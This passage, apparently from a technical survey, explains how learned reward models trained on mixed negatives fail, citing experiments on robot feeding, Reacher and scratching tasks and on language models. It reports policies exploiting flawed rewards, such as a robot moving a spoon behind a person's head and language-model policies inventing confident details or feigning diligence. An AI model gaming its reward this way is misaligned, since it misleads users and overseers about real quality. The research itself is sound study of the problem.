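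Harm in conversations can have the same structure. Wang and colleagues label refusal trajectories by their worst unsafe episode. If a score were instead summed over turns, with 0.5 for each helpful turn, 0 for a proper refusal and −3 for a violation, nine helpful turns followed by a violation would score 1.5, while two helpful turns followed by a proper refusal would score only 1.0. The evaluators they tested often made this kind of mistake, overlooking a violation at the end of a long and otherwise successful conversation. Most of those evaluators do not sum scores across turns, so the error can also arise in other ways.

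### Failures missing from the negative set

If a kind of negative has a share of zero, the comparisons put no upper bound on its score. Suppose the designer of the patrol robot collects only left-turners as negatives. As before, a left turn scores −0.59 and a right turn 1.61, so always turning right scores highest. A robot that turns right 90% of the time is as bad as the left-turners, but it averages 1.39 per step, compared with 0.51 for the intended robot. The reward model ranks the positive first in 80% of two-turn pairs against left-turners but in only 20% against right-turners.

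The share of right-turners needed to correct this depends on the model. If they make up a share $q$ of the negatives, the exact score for two right turns is $\log\big(0.25/(0.01+0.8q)\big)$. It falls from 3.22 with no right-turners to 2.63 with 1% and 1.02 with 10%, where it equals the score of the mixed routes. Above 10%, a model that scores whole routes ranks two right turns below a mixed route. A model that adds up rewards for single turns gives right turns a higher reward than left turns until right-turners make up half of the negatives, when the two rewards become equal. A small sample of a missing kind of negative may therefore be enough to correct a flexible model but not a simple one.

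The theory does not guarantee correct rewards for kinds of negative that are missing from the training data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the best-fitting model recovers the right probabilities for the comparisons that occur in the data, but this result does not cover behaviour outside both the positive and negative sets. For linear rewards, they also show that connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the training pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. If no positive or negative pressed hard on the cheek, the pairs would hardly vary in force, and this value would be near zero. Regularisation would then keep the weight on force close to zero, so force would barely affect the reward. A missing kind of negative may therefore be rewarded if it exaggerates something that distinguishes positives from the known negatives. Otherwise, it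 may merely go unpenalised.

The negatives used to train robot reward models may only partly cover opening the wrong object. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies on a simulated drawer task with a distractor that the robot could open by mistake. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of trials and failed by acting on the wrong object in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's rewards raised both figures. Training on the true reward raised success at least as much but left wrong-object failures unchanged. The policies trained on Robometer ended with 9.2 percentage points (±3.8) more of these failures. Wrong-object failures also increased in a repetition with new training runs and in three runs with RoboReward-8B.

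Robometer's training pairs include mismatched instructions, but a robot that opens the wrong object in the right scene resembles a success much more closely than a video of another task does. A training set can therefore include a kind of negative but miss its most dangerous form. *CriticHack* did not vary the reward models' training data, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Accuracy for each kind of failure

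Researchers in medical imaging have studied the effects of pooled labels for longer. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers both solid and subsolid tumours. It found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The affected subsets tended to be rare, with poor labels or subtle distinguishing features, or to have a misleading cue that accompanied the disease. The studies concern ordinary classifiers, but a reward model trained on set-based pairs is in effect also a classifier.

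The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than a misplaced one. Larger versions of the same model score about the same as smaller ones, so the survey attributes such gaps to other causes, starting with the training data. Reward models learn mostly from successes and synthetic negatives, but most real setbacks occur at the end of a failed attempt or after a drop.

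Training on real failures helps evaluators detect some kinds of failure more than others. Among specialised evaluators that use a single camera view, VLAC-Cut is the best at detecting when progress falls. It was trained on recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, yet it misses most cases in which the robot undoes something it had already achieved. The survey recommends measuring how many setbacks of each cause an evaluator detects, and comparing that with how often it reports a setback overall. Otherwise, an evaluator that reported setbacks everywhere would appear to detect every kind.

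Overall accuracy can hide very large differences between kinds of negatives. Only 51 of the 1,171 pairs in Plan-RewardBench concern refusals. The table below shows the overall accuracy calculated from Wang and colleagues' published accuracies for each group, first weighted by the number of pairs in each group and then as if half of all pairs concerned refusals.

| Evaluator | Refusals (%) | All other pairs (%) | Benchmark mix (%) | Half refusals (%) |
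|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B | 40.7 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 56.9 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 68.3 | 69.0 | 76.5 |

With the benchmark's own mix, the three evaluators score almost the same. With the other mix, they are up to 21 points apart, and the one that was narrowly ahead comes last. The figures for refusals are imprecise because there are so few pairs, but the gap between 41% and 85% is far too large to be due to chance. None of these evaluators was trained on the benchmark, so the table shows only how a change of mix affects test results, not training.

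Wang and colleagues avoid the problem partly by averaging over groups instead of pairs. They decided against adding refusal pairs to even out the groups, because forcing more examples of a rare kind tends to produce negatives that are uninformative or reveal how they were made.

There is less direct evidence about training on different mixes of negatives. Pukdee and colleagues varied the negatives from easy to hard, but they changed the positives at the same time to keep the target score the same. A designer with a fixed set of good recordings cannot do that, so changing the negatives also changes what the reward model learns. Pukdee and colleagues suggest allowing such changes as long as the new target is still desirable, but leave open how to find suitable ones. The results from removing Robometer's sources of negatives one at a time do not include accuracy for each kind of failure.

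### When a mixed negative set does no harm

Many mixed sets of negatives cause no trouble. If all the failures share a feature that no success has, such as food never reaching the mouth, even a simple model can reject them all by that feature. A model also won't treat two kinds of failure unequally because of a difference it cannot detect. *No Subclass Left Behind* points out that if one subclass has a higher error rate than another, the model's features must separate the two to some degree.

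Mixing different kinds of negatives is harmless when three conditions all hold. First, the model is flexible enough to represent the score against the mixture, including any dependence on history. Second, the negatives include enough examples of every kind of failure that the model will have to score. Third, the user only needs to tell intended behaviour from the rest, not to rank one failure against another.

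Under these conditions, the bounds from the beginning of the section guarantee the right order over a wide range of shares. Suppose a good trajectory scores at least 3 against every kind separately, and a bad one of kind $k$ scores −3 against its own kind. Mixing cannot lower the good trajectory's score below 3, and it raises the bad one's to at most $-3+\log(1/w_k)$. The good trajectory therefore stays ahead as long as

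$$w_k>e^{-6}\approx0.0025.$$

A kind that makes up 1% of the negatives is well within this limit. But the guarantee applies to the exact density ratio, which a model has to estimate from recordings. In a set of 200 negative recordings, 1% is two, which may be too few to show what that kind of failure looks like.

A filter that discards bad recordings can meet all three conditions if new failures resemble the old ones. A program that picks the best of several attempts can also meet them if at least one attempt is good. If every attempt has failed, the program has to choose between failures, and the share of each kind of failure in the negative set again influences which one it picks. This is nearly always the situation early in a policy's training.

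## What happens when a policy is trained on the learned reward

When the reward model is used as a filter, it only scores existing recordings, but a policy trained on it keeps producing new behaviour and adjusting it to raise its score. The policy therefore soon reaches trajectories that are in neither the positive nor the negative set. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that the reward model scores this new behaviour correctly.

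### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

Suppose that in 98% of a feeding robot's recordings the spoon ends at the mouth or in front of it, and in 2% it ends behind the head. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, but the learned reward rises as the spoon moves from front to back. The two rewards agree on every pair of recordings from the front. They can disagree only on pairs that include a recording from behind the head, which make up $1-0.98^2\approx4\%$ of all pairs. The learned reward therefore ranks at least 96% of pairs correctly, yet a policy that maximises it moves the spoon behind the head every time. The reward that rose with speed led the vehicle to drive too fast in a similar way.

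Other errors do less harm. Suppose that true quality and learned score are normally distributed across recordings with a correlation of $\rho$, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The learned score then orders a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

For $\rho=0.8$, the model's accuracy is about 80%. A trajectory that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, so a fifth of the apparent gain is not real, but a higher score still means better behaviour on average. This model would be better for training a policy than the 96% accurate one, despite its lower accuracy.

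The effect of errors in the learned reward depends on which responses they affect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces most failures of this kind in language models to errors among the highest-scoring responses. A policy trained on a reward with such errors can look acceptable while it stays close to the starting model, then do much worse as it moves further away.

### Three tasks with accurate but harmful rewards

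Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but yields bad behaviour when a policy trains on it. Besides feeding, they studied two other simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target with its tip, and in the scratching task, a robot must scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task they followed the same procedure as for feeding, again with 52,326 pairs, and measured accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories.

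| Task | Pair accuracy (%) | Success, learned reward (%) | Success, true reward (%) | Learned return of the first policy | Learned return of the second policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The first policy was trained on the learned reward and the second on the true reward. All figures for policies are averages over three training runs. The last two columns show that the worse policy had the higher return under the learned reward on every task. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the problem was the reward itself.

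To find the fault, the researchers calculated how the learned reward responds to small changes in each input. The feeding robot's inputs included the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Because the spoon approached from the front in most trajectories, this difference predicted the true reward almost as well as the distance did. The learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate in one direction, even after the spoon passed the mouth, where a correct reward would start to fall. The resulting policy still fed the person in 60% of trials, but its average true return was −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

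In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below a successful reach. But fast rotation was slightly more common in high-reward states, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The arm spun much faster than in any recording, so even that small weight produced a large return. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch, because the learned reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints.

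More comparisons of the same kind helped only on some tasks. As their number rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. Success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%, although pair accuracy rose from 87% to 93%. But misidentification can be avoided. For a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger data sets gave a learned reward that largely agreed with the true one.

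### Distractors, wrong labels and hidden causes

A distractor is an input that has no effect on the true reward but may correlate with it in the recordings. In Reacher, these include the angles and speeds of the joints. Tien and colleagues found that removing them greatly improved the policy, and that performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there, the difference between spoon and mouth, affects the true reward. This fix also requires knowing which inputs are distractors.

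Labelling errors made the policies much worse, often without lowering pair accuracy. The researchers simulated four imperfect judges. One followed the Bradley-Terry rule, one gave less weight to earlier moments, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and its errors were exactly the kind the fit assumes. Even so, the policy did far worse than with perfect labels, although pair accuracy was at least as high. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to a worse policy than a reward model with 98.5% accuracy that was trained on less data.

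A measure called EPIC helps explain this. It estimates how far apart two reward functions are on a chosen set of states and actions, ignoring differences that cannot change the best policy. On the recordings used for training, the feeding reward learned from the Bradley-Terry judge was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 versus 0.165). On the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was farther away (0.164 versus 0.130). Similarly, a larger network matched the true reward better on the recordings but worse on the states that the policies reached.

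Sometimes the reward model's inputs leave out something the judge cares about. In another feeding experiment, the researchers removed the information about the food from the inputs. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in only 4% of trials, compared with 97% when the information was included. The size of the drop is uncertain because that 97% is far above the 60% in the main experiment. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without the food information, so the robot could do the task without it, but it was needed to learn the reward.

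Giving the reward model all the relevant inputs may not be enough either. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since its last contact and does not press too hard. The model had the data for all three conditions but did not learn to combine them. When the researchers added one input showing whether a scratch had occurred, performance improved drastically.

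They also tried to keep the policy close to the recordings. They trained a classifier in advance to tell recorded behaviour from behaviour produced during reinforcement learning, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. This made performance worse, because the policy could now exploit errors in the classifier too. In a preliminary test of fresh comparisons, they added ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, labelled them by the true reward and continued training both networks. Pair accuracy stayed high and the policies stayed poor. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting answers throughout training helped a great deal, but this result suggests that it is not always enough. (Methods that add the policy's own behaviour as negatives use it differently, since they need no new judgements.)

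### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

Reward misidentification is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralisation because both produce a capable policy that does the wrong thing. The mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese is an example of goal misgeneralisation. It was trained on a correct reward, but in its training mazes it could earn that reward just by heading for the corner.

A policy can fail because its training reward is wrong or because it has learned a goal other than the one rewarded. We can tell which by using the training reward to score both the failing policy and one known to behave well, in a situation where the first fails. In the game, the mouse that finds the cheese scores higher, so the reward is right and the policy has learned another goal. In the feeding task, the robot that reaches behind the head scores higher under the learned reward, so the reward is wrong.

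The test can also reveal ordinary training failures. Under the reward learned from the running robot's largest data set, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. Tien and colleagues therefore attribute that robot's poor performance mainly to reinforcement learning, which failed to find behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward.

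The two problems need different remedies. More varied training mazes would have separated the cheese from the corner, but more practice runs would not correct a feeding reward that rises behind the head. Using a learned reward adds the risk that the reward itself is wrong. Even if it matches the true reward perfectly, a policy trained on it can still learn the wrong goal.

### Preferences with reasons

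A comparison records which trajectory is better but not why. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short written reason to each comparison. In their example, a robot should pick up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box is always red during training. A model that rewards picking up red boxes fits the preferences perfectly. The reason "the box is larger" is meant to rule out colour as the explanation.

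Their method, ReCouPLe, represents everything as vectors, or lists of numbers. A trainable network converts a trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A language model, which stays fixed, converts the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's vector into a part along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

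$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel,\qquad r=\phi_\parallel\cdot\theta+\phi_\perp\cdot\theta .$$

For example, let $\psi=(1,0)$ and $\theta=(0.8,0.6)$. Suppose the preferred trajectory has the vector $(2,1)$ and the other has $(1,3)$. Their rewards are 2.2 and 2.6, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. The parts along the reason contribute 1.6 and 0.8, and the remainders contribute 0.6 and 1.8. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit could correct the order by changing either part, including whatever the remainder encodes about colour. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the parts along the reason, which pushes 1.6 and 0.8 further apart. A second loss, the squared difference between the remainders, pulls 0.6 and 1.8 together.

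A looser version only encourages the difference along the reason to exceed the difference in the remainder, and also applies the usual loss to the full reward. It suits comparisons where the trajectories differ in several relevant ways. Both the strict and looser versions limit the reason's share of the reward so that the remainder keeps some information about the task.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with a large cube and a small one. The robot had to pick, push, place or pull the large cube, which was always red in two of these four tasks and always blue in the other two. They trained the reward models on two or all four tasks, then swapped the colours and measured pair accuracy again. The table compares ReCouPLe with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

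| Task after swapping colours | Tasks in training | Input | Without reasons (%) | Strict (%) | Loose (%) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick | 2 | Measurements | 60.0 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Place | 2 | Measurements | 82.0 | 94.0 | 80.7 |
| Pull | 4 | Measurements | 90.7 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Pick | 4 | Camera images | 53.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Pull | 4 | Camera images | 58.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 |

The gains are largest with camera images, where models are especially likely to rely on colour. A model trained on images of the picking task alone chose correctly in only 17% of pairs after the swap, far worse than guessing. Reasons helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons had them, with the strict version still reaching 78% on the first task in the table.

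The researchers then trained on three tasks from another simulator and tested the reward models on a fourth. Accuracy was 66% for the strict version and 63% for the loose one, compared with 55% without reasons. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often, up to twice as often on the new task. However, these policies learned from fixed sets of recordings instead of trying out their own behaviour, so the experiments provide less evidence about the open-ended search that led the Reacher arm to spin.

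A program supplied all the preferences and reasons. In the cube tasks the reasons were always correct, but people may give wrong or incomplete ones. The larger cube was also red in some tasks and blue in others. If it had been red in every task, the network could have represented redness along the direction for "larger", and neither loss would have exposed the mistake. A reason is therefore most useful when the true cause and the misleading cue don't always occur together in the recordings.

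Manufactured negatives would suit this method because whoever edits a good trajectory knows which fault they introduced and could give it as the reason. The experiments did not test this.

### Over-optimised language models

Researchers working on language models usually call this problem reward over-optimisation. Lambert describes it as a reward model's score that keeps improving during training while actual quality eventually declines. To measure it, researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They label pairs with the gold model, fit a smaller reward model to those labels, train a policy on the smaller model, and then score the policy's responses with the gold model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, describe the typical result from 2023, in which the gold score rises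 and then falls.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) used this design to compare two Bradley-Terry reward models with the same pair accuracy, 79.8%, one built from a small Qwen model and the other from a small Llama model. To match their accuracy, the researchers trained the Qwen version on only 3,000 pairs, because it had reached 86.6% with 20,000. They then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy on each reward model, with three runs per combination. Each run lasted 600 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step, and included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models.

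They put both scores on a common scale and measured the share of the gain in learned reward that the gold score did not confirm:

$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in learned score}}.$$

They also asked each policy 300 factual questions, and about 300 more about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Unconfirmed gain (%) | Factual questions unanswered (%) | Details invented (%) |
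|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | – | 10 | 83 |
| Llama | None (starting model) | – | 21 | 95 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41 | 10 | 97 |
| Llama | Qwen | 61 | 10 | 100 |
| Qwen | Llama | 43 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama | Llama | 66 | 98 | 30 |

Two equally accurate reward models produced opposite faults in the policies trained on them. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented such details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it usually explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They invented details less often, but the Llama policy answered only 2% of the ordinary questions correctly, down from 35%.

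Neither reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a question suggested a wrong answer, responses that adopted it scored about as well as those that did not, but training did not make the policies much more likely to adopt such suggestions. Training mainly amplified faults that raised the score and left those that did not affect it about as common as before.

The gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on moving away from the starting model. In one run, the unconfirmed share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Under the normal distribution described earlier, an accuracy of 80% would correspond to a constant share of about 20%. This comparison is rough because the researchers kept only pairs that the gold score separated. Still, the rise suggests that the reward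 model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the training data.

More training data reduced the problem. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, without training a policy, the unconfirmed share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000. The main experiments used models with one to two billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones. The gold score is an imperfect standard, although two language-model judges agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

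### Testing more than pair accuracy

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found only a weak positive relationship between the accuracy of reward models and the performance of policies trained on them. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still train a policy slowly because its rewards are too close together. For example, a reward of 0.50 for a bad response and 0.51 for a good one gives the policy little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if the rewards vary too little across the starting policy's responses. The same reward model can therefore suit one starting policy and not another, so a designer has to test it with the policy it will train.

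Better test sets also help predict over-optimisation. Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of testing 14 reward models for mathematics, not all of them Bradley-Terry models. They measured over-optimisation by how far each model's score diverged from actual correctness as it picked the best of up to 1,024 answers. Accuracy on pairs of a human solution and a wrong answer from a single language model explained only 3% of the differences in over-optimisation. The human solutions were much shorter, so a model could do well on such pairs by judging length. Accuracy on groups of three correct and three incorrect answers from many language models explained 94%. But no single test was best at predicting both over-optimisation and how well trained policies performed.

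A test should also use the starting policy's own behaviour and report each kind of failure separately. *CriticHack* explains why with a standard result. Suppose that training maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

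If $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, a kind of behaviour becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the overall average.

In the drawer task, the average reward from Robometer was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored above average, so training should make both more common, and it did. A random success had an 85% chance of outscoring a random failure, but only a 54% chance of outscoring a random wrong-drawer failure. The 85% figure was high because most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise.

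The researchers turned this into a test that requires no policy training. They recorded between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, labelled the outcomes and compared the average rewards for different outcomes. The prediction was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made it before training in seven. In one task, a robot had to stack the correct one of two cubes. The test predicted a problem in one of three arrangements, where the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it fell to zero. The reward was Robometer's estimate of success instead of a Bradley-Terry score, but the calculation applies to any fixed reward.

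Because the reward appears in an exponent, its size matters as well as the order it implies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) objects that Bradley-Terry training learns only relative order and does not ensure that the learned reward is numerically close to the true one. This concern is reasonable when each pair is judged only once, but it is too strong when judges compare the same pair many times, because how often they disagree reveals the size of the difference.

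Tests on the starting policy cannot reveal behaviour that appears only later, such as the spinning arm, so a designer has to train a policy and examine what it does. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, regard this as the gold standard for language models but too expensive for routine use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the result also depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of computing. One training run is therefore weak evidence about the reward model. The same paper warns that if human approval is used both to train the reward model and to judge the policy, the reward model and the evaluation are likely to share errors. People who overlook a hard push in the training videos will probably overlook it in the finished policy too, so a test of a feeding robot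 should measure the force directly.

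## Methods for varied and mislabelled negatives

A negative set may lack some kinds of failure or include successes labelled as failures. The reward model may also score harmful failures above harmless ones, or be too simple for a set that mixes many kinds of failure. To address these problems, a designer can change the data, add comparisons between negatives, or change the reward model.

### Adding the policy's own behaviour

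The feeding robot could earn reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head partly because few recordings showed that behaviour. VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, gathers such recordings automatically. The user supplies only examples of success. VICE trains a classifier to distinguish these from the current policy's behaviour, trains the policy on the classifier's output, and repeats. If the policy's new behaviour fools the classifier, VICE adds that behaviour to the negatives, and retraining the classifier lowers its score.

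The classifier estimates the probability that a state $s$ and action $a$ came from the examples as

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is the learned reward. The log odds are $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so $f$ equals the log density ratio plus the log probability of the action under the policy. The same correction removed the patrol robot's preference for right turns. Without it, an action could earn reward merely because the policy seldom takes it.

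The original method was impractical for real robots. It needed millions of steps of practice and, with camera images, about 50,000 examples of success, according to Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They let the program reuse old experience as negatives and ask a person for labels. At fixed intervals, the program looks at the states reached since the last question, picks the one the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and asks the person whether the task is complete. Asking about the states with the most uncertain ratings worked less well. The policy is trained to get high scores, so the errors that matter most are failures that score highly.

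The researchers tested this on a robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into a free slot on a shelf, using only camera images as input. Each task had 80 examples of success, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | VICE and questions (%) | Questions only (%) | VICE only (%) | Fixed classifier (%) |
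|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mug | 25 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloth | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Book | 75 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Ten trials show how reliable a trained policy is, but not how often training would produce a good one. Separate simulated experiments, with five training runs per method, give some evidence of this. The tasks were pushing a mug, opening a cabinet door and picking up a ball. On the door and ball tasks, VICE alone and questions alone each worked in some runs and failed in others, while the combination was much more consistent.

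VICE supplies missing kinds of failure, but the policy has to produce a failure before that failure can become a negative. Outside a simulator, a feeding robot would have to jab someone before a jab could be used as a negative. The answers don't rank failures either, since a jab and an arm that never moves both get a "no". The mix of negatives depends on what the policy does, so the failure it repeats most tends to score lowest. When the policy stops making that failure, the failure becomes rarer among the latest negatives and its exact score rises again. Keeping old experience, as Singh and colleagues do, slows this down.

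VICE has remained in use. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers it in a software package for training real robots, alongside fixed classifiers and hand-written rewards.

### When the policy starts to succeed

VICE labels everything the policy does as negative, including its successes, so the number of false negatives grows as the policy improves. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the policy's trajectories are successes that look just like the examples, and failures never look like them. The exact score of a success is then $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 when $\alpha$ is 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%.

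If the classifier were exact, failures would still score lower than successes despite the false negatives. But a classifier fitted to limited data may learn to detect quirks of the examples, as with Ibarz and colleagues' human demonstrations, and successes without those quirks may then score as badly as failures. The questions help somewhat because a "yes" adds the state to the positives, but the same state also stays among the negatives.

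In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured the damage from false negatives in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Their baseline was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which resembles VICE but learns from whole demonstrations. As a diagnostic test, they used the true reward to remove the agent's successful attempts from the negatives, without ever giving that reward to the agent.

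They also proposed a correction that does not need the true reward. It pairs each of the agent's trajectories with an instruction the agent was not following. For example, a trajectory that reaches the yellow key almost certainly fails "go to the blue ball", however well the agent followed its original instruction. Robometer applies the same idea to recorded videos by pairing them with mismatched instructions.

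A classifier might detect a swapped instruction without using the behaviour, for example when the instruction mentions a blue ball and the room contains none. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones, and averaged the two rewards. The table shows success rates with about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations, depending on the task, averaged over three training runs.

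| Task | Copying actions (%) | GAIL (%) | GAIL, successes removed (%) | Swapped instructions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Go to an object | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Pick up an object by location | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Put one object next to another | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |

Removing the false negatives made a very large difference. More demonstrations did not fully solve the problem for ordinary GAIL. With 64 times as many, it still stayed below 99% on every task, while copying the actions reached at least 99.9%.

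On the last task, swapping instructions worked far better than removing the successes, so it must do more than avoid false negatives. One likely reason is that it creates hard negatives. For example, a swapped instruction can force the classifier to distinguish putting the ball next to the key from putting the key next to the ball.

The method needs a task with several possible instructions. To teach the single instruction "go to the red ball", the researchers trained the agent on demonstrations of many objects and tested it on the red ball. It succeeded in 98.9% of trials, compared with 78.5% for GAIL trained on the same number of red-ball demonstrations. Swapping instructions mainly teaches the classifier about pursuing the wrong goal. A robot that jabs the person it is feeding has the right goal, so relabelling the jab as a failed attempt to wipe the person's mouth teaches the reward model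 little about force.

Żołna and colleagues describe an alternative from AGILE, a 2019 system that leaves the highest-scoring behaviour out of the negatives. This probably removes many successes, but it may also remove the failures that fool the classifier, which are the ones VICE was designed to catch.

### Treating the negatives as an unknown mixture

Positive-unlabelled learning keeps all the policy's recordings but stops calling them failures. It assumes that a share $\eta$ of them are successes that resemble the examples, and that the rest are failures. Let $\ell_1$ be the classifier's loss on a recording if the correct label is "success", and $\ell_0$ its loss if the correct label is "failure". The average of $\ell_0$ over the unlabelled recordings is

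$$\mathbb E_u[\ell_0]=\eta\,\mathbb E_+[\ell_0]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb E_-[\ell_0],$$

where $u$, $+$ and $-$ stand for unlabelled recordings, successes and failures. The program cannot calculate the last average directly, because nobody has labelled any failures. It can calculate the other two and subtract:

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb E_-[\ell_0]=\mathbb E_u[\ell_0]-\eta\,\mathbb E_+[\ell_0].$$

An ordinary classifier would minimise $\eta\,\mathbb E_+[\ell_1]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb E_-[\ell_0]$. Substituting for the last term gives a loss that needs only successes and unlabelled recordings:

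$$L=\eta\,\mathbb E_+[\ell_1]+\mathbb E_u[\ell_0]-\eta\,\mathbb E_+[\ell_0].$$

Suppose that 30% of the unlabelled recordings are successes. Labelling every unlabelled recording a failure gives an average loss of 1.0, and labelling the known successes as failures gives an average loss of 2.5. If the hidden successes have the same average loss as the known ones, they contribute $0.3\times2.5=0.75$ of the 1.0. The failures contribute the remaining 0.25, an average of $0.25/0.7\approx0.36$ each, so the classifier already recognises them fairly well.

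If the designer guesses a share of 50% instead, the failures' contribution comes out as $1.0-0.5\times2.5=-0.25$, which is impossible because losses cannot be negative. A neural network can produce the same result by memorising the known successes, which makes the subtracted term as large as it likes. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, therefore adopt a correction that replaces the difference with

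$$\max\big(-\beta,\;\mathbb E_u[\ell_0]-\eta\,\mathbb E_+[\ell_0]\big),$$

where $\beta\ge0$ allows for some random variation between small batches of data.

They trained classifiers, but the subtraction also works for Bradley-Terry pairs. Let $L_{+u}$ be the average loss when a known success is the recorded winner over an unlabelled trajectory, and $L_{++}$ the average loss when both come from the known successes. The average loss against true failures is then

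$$L_{+-}=\frac{L_{+u}-\eta\,L_{++}}{1-\eta}.$$

Xu and Denil tested their classifier on three simulated tasks: walking, lifting an object and stacking one block on another. Every method learned to walk. On lifting, ordinary GAIL failed from the start. GAIL with altered training images learned the task, but the positive-unlabelled version learned faster and came close to the expert's performance. The positive-unlabelled version also did much better at stacking, though it fell short of the best possible performance. The results are averages over five training runs.

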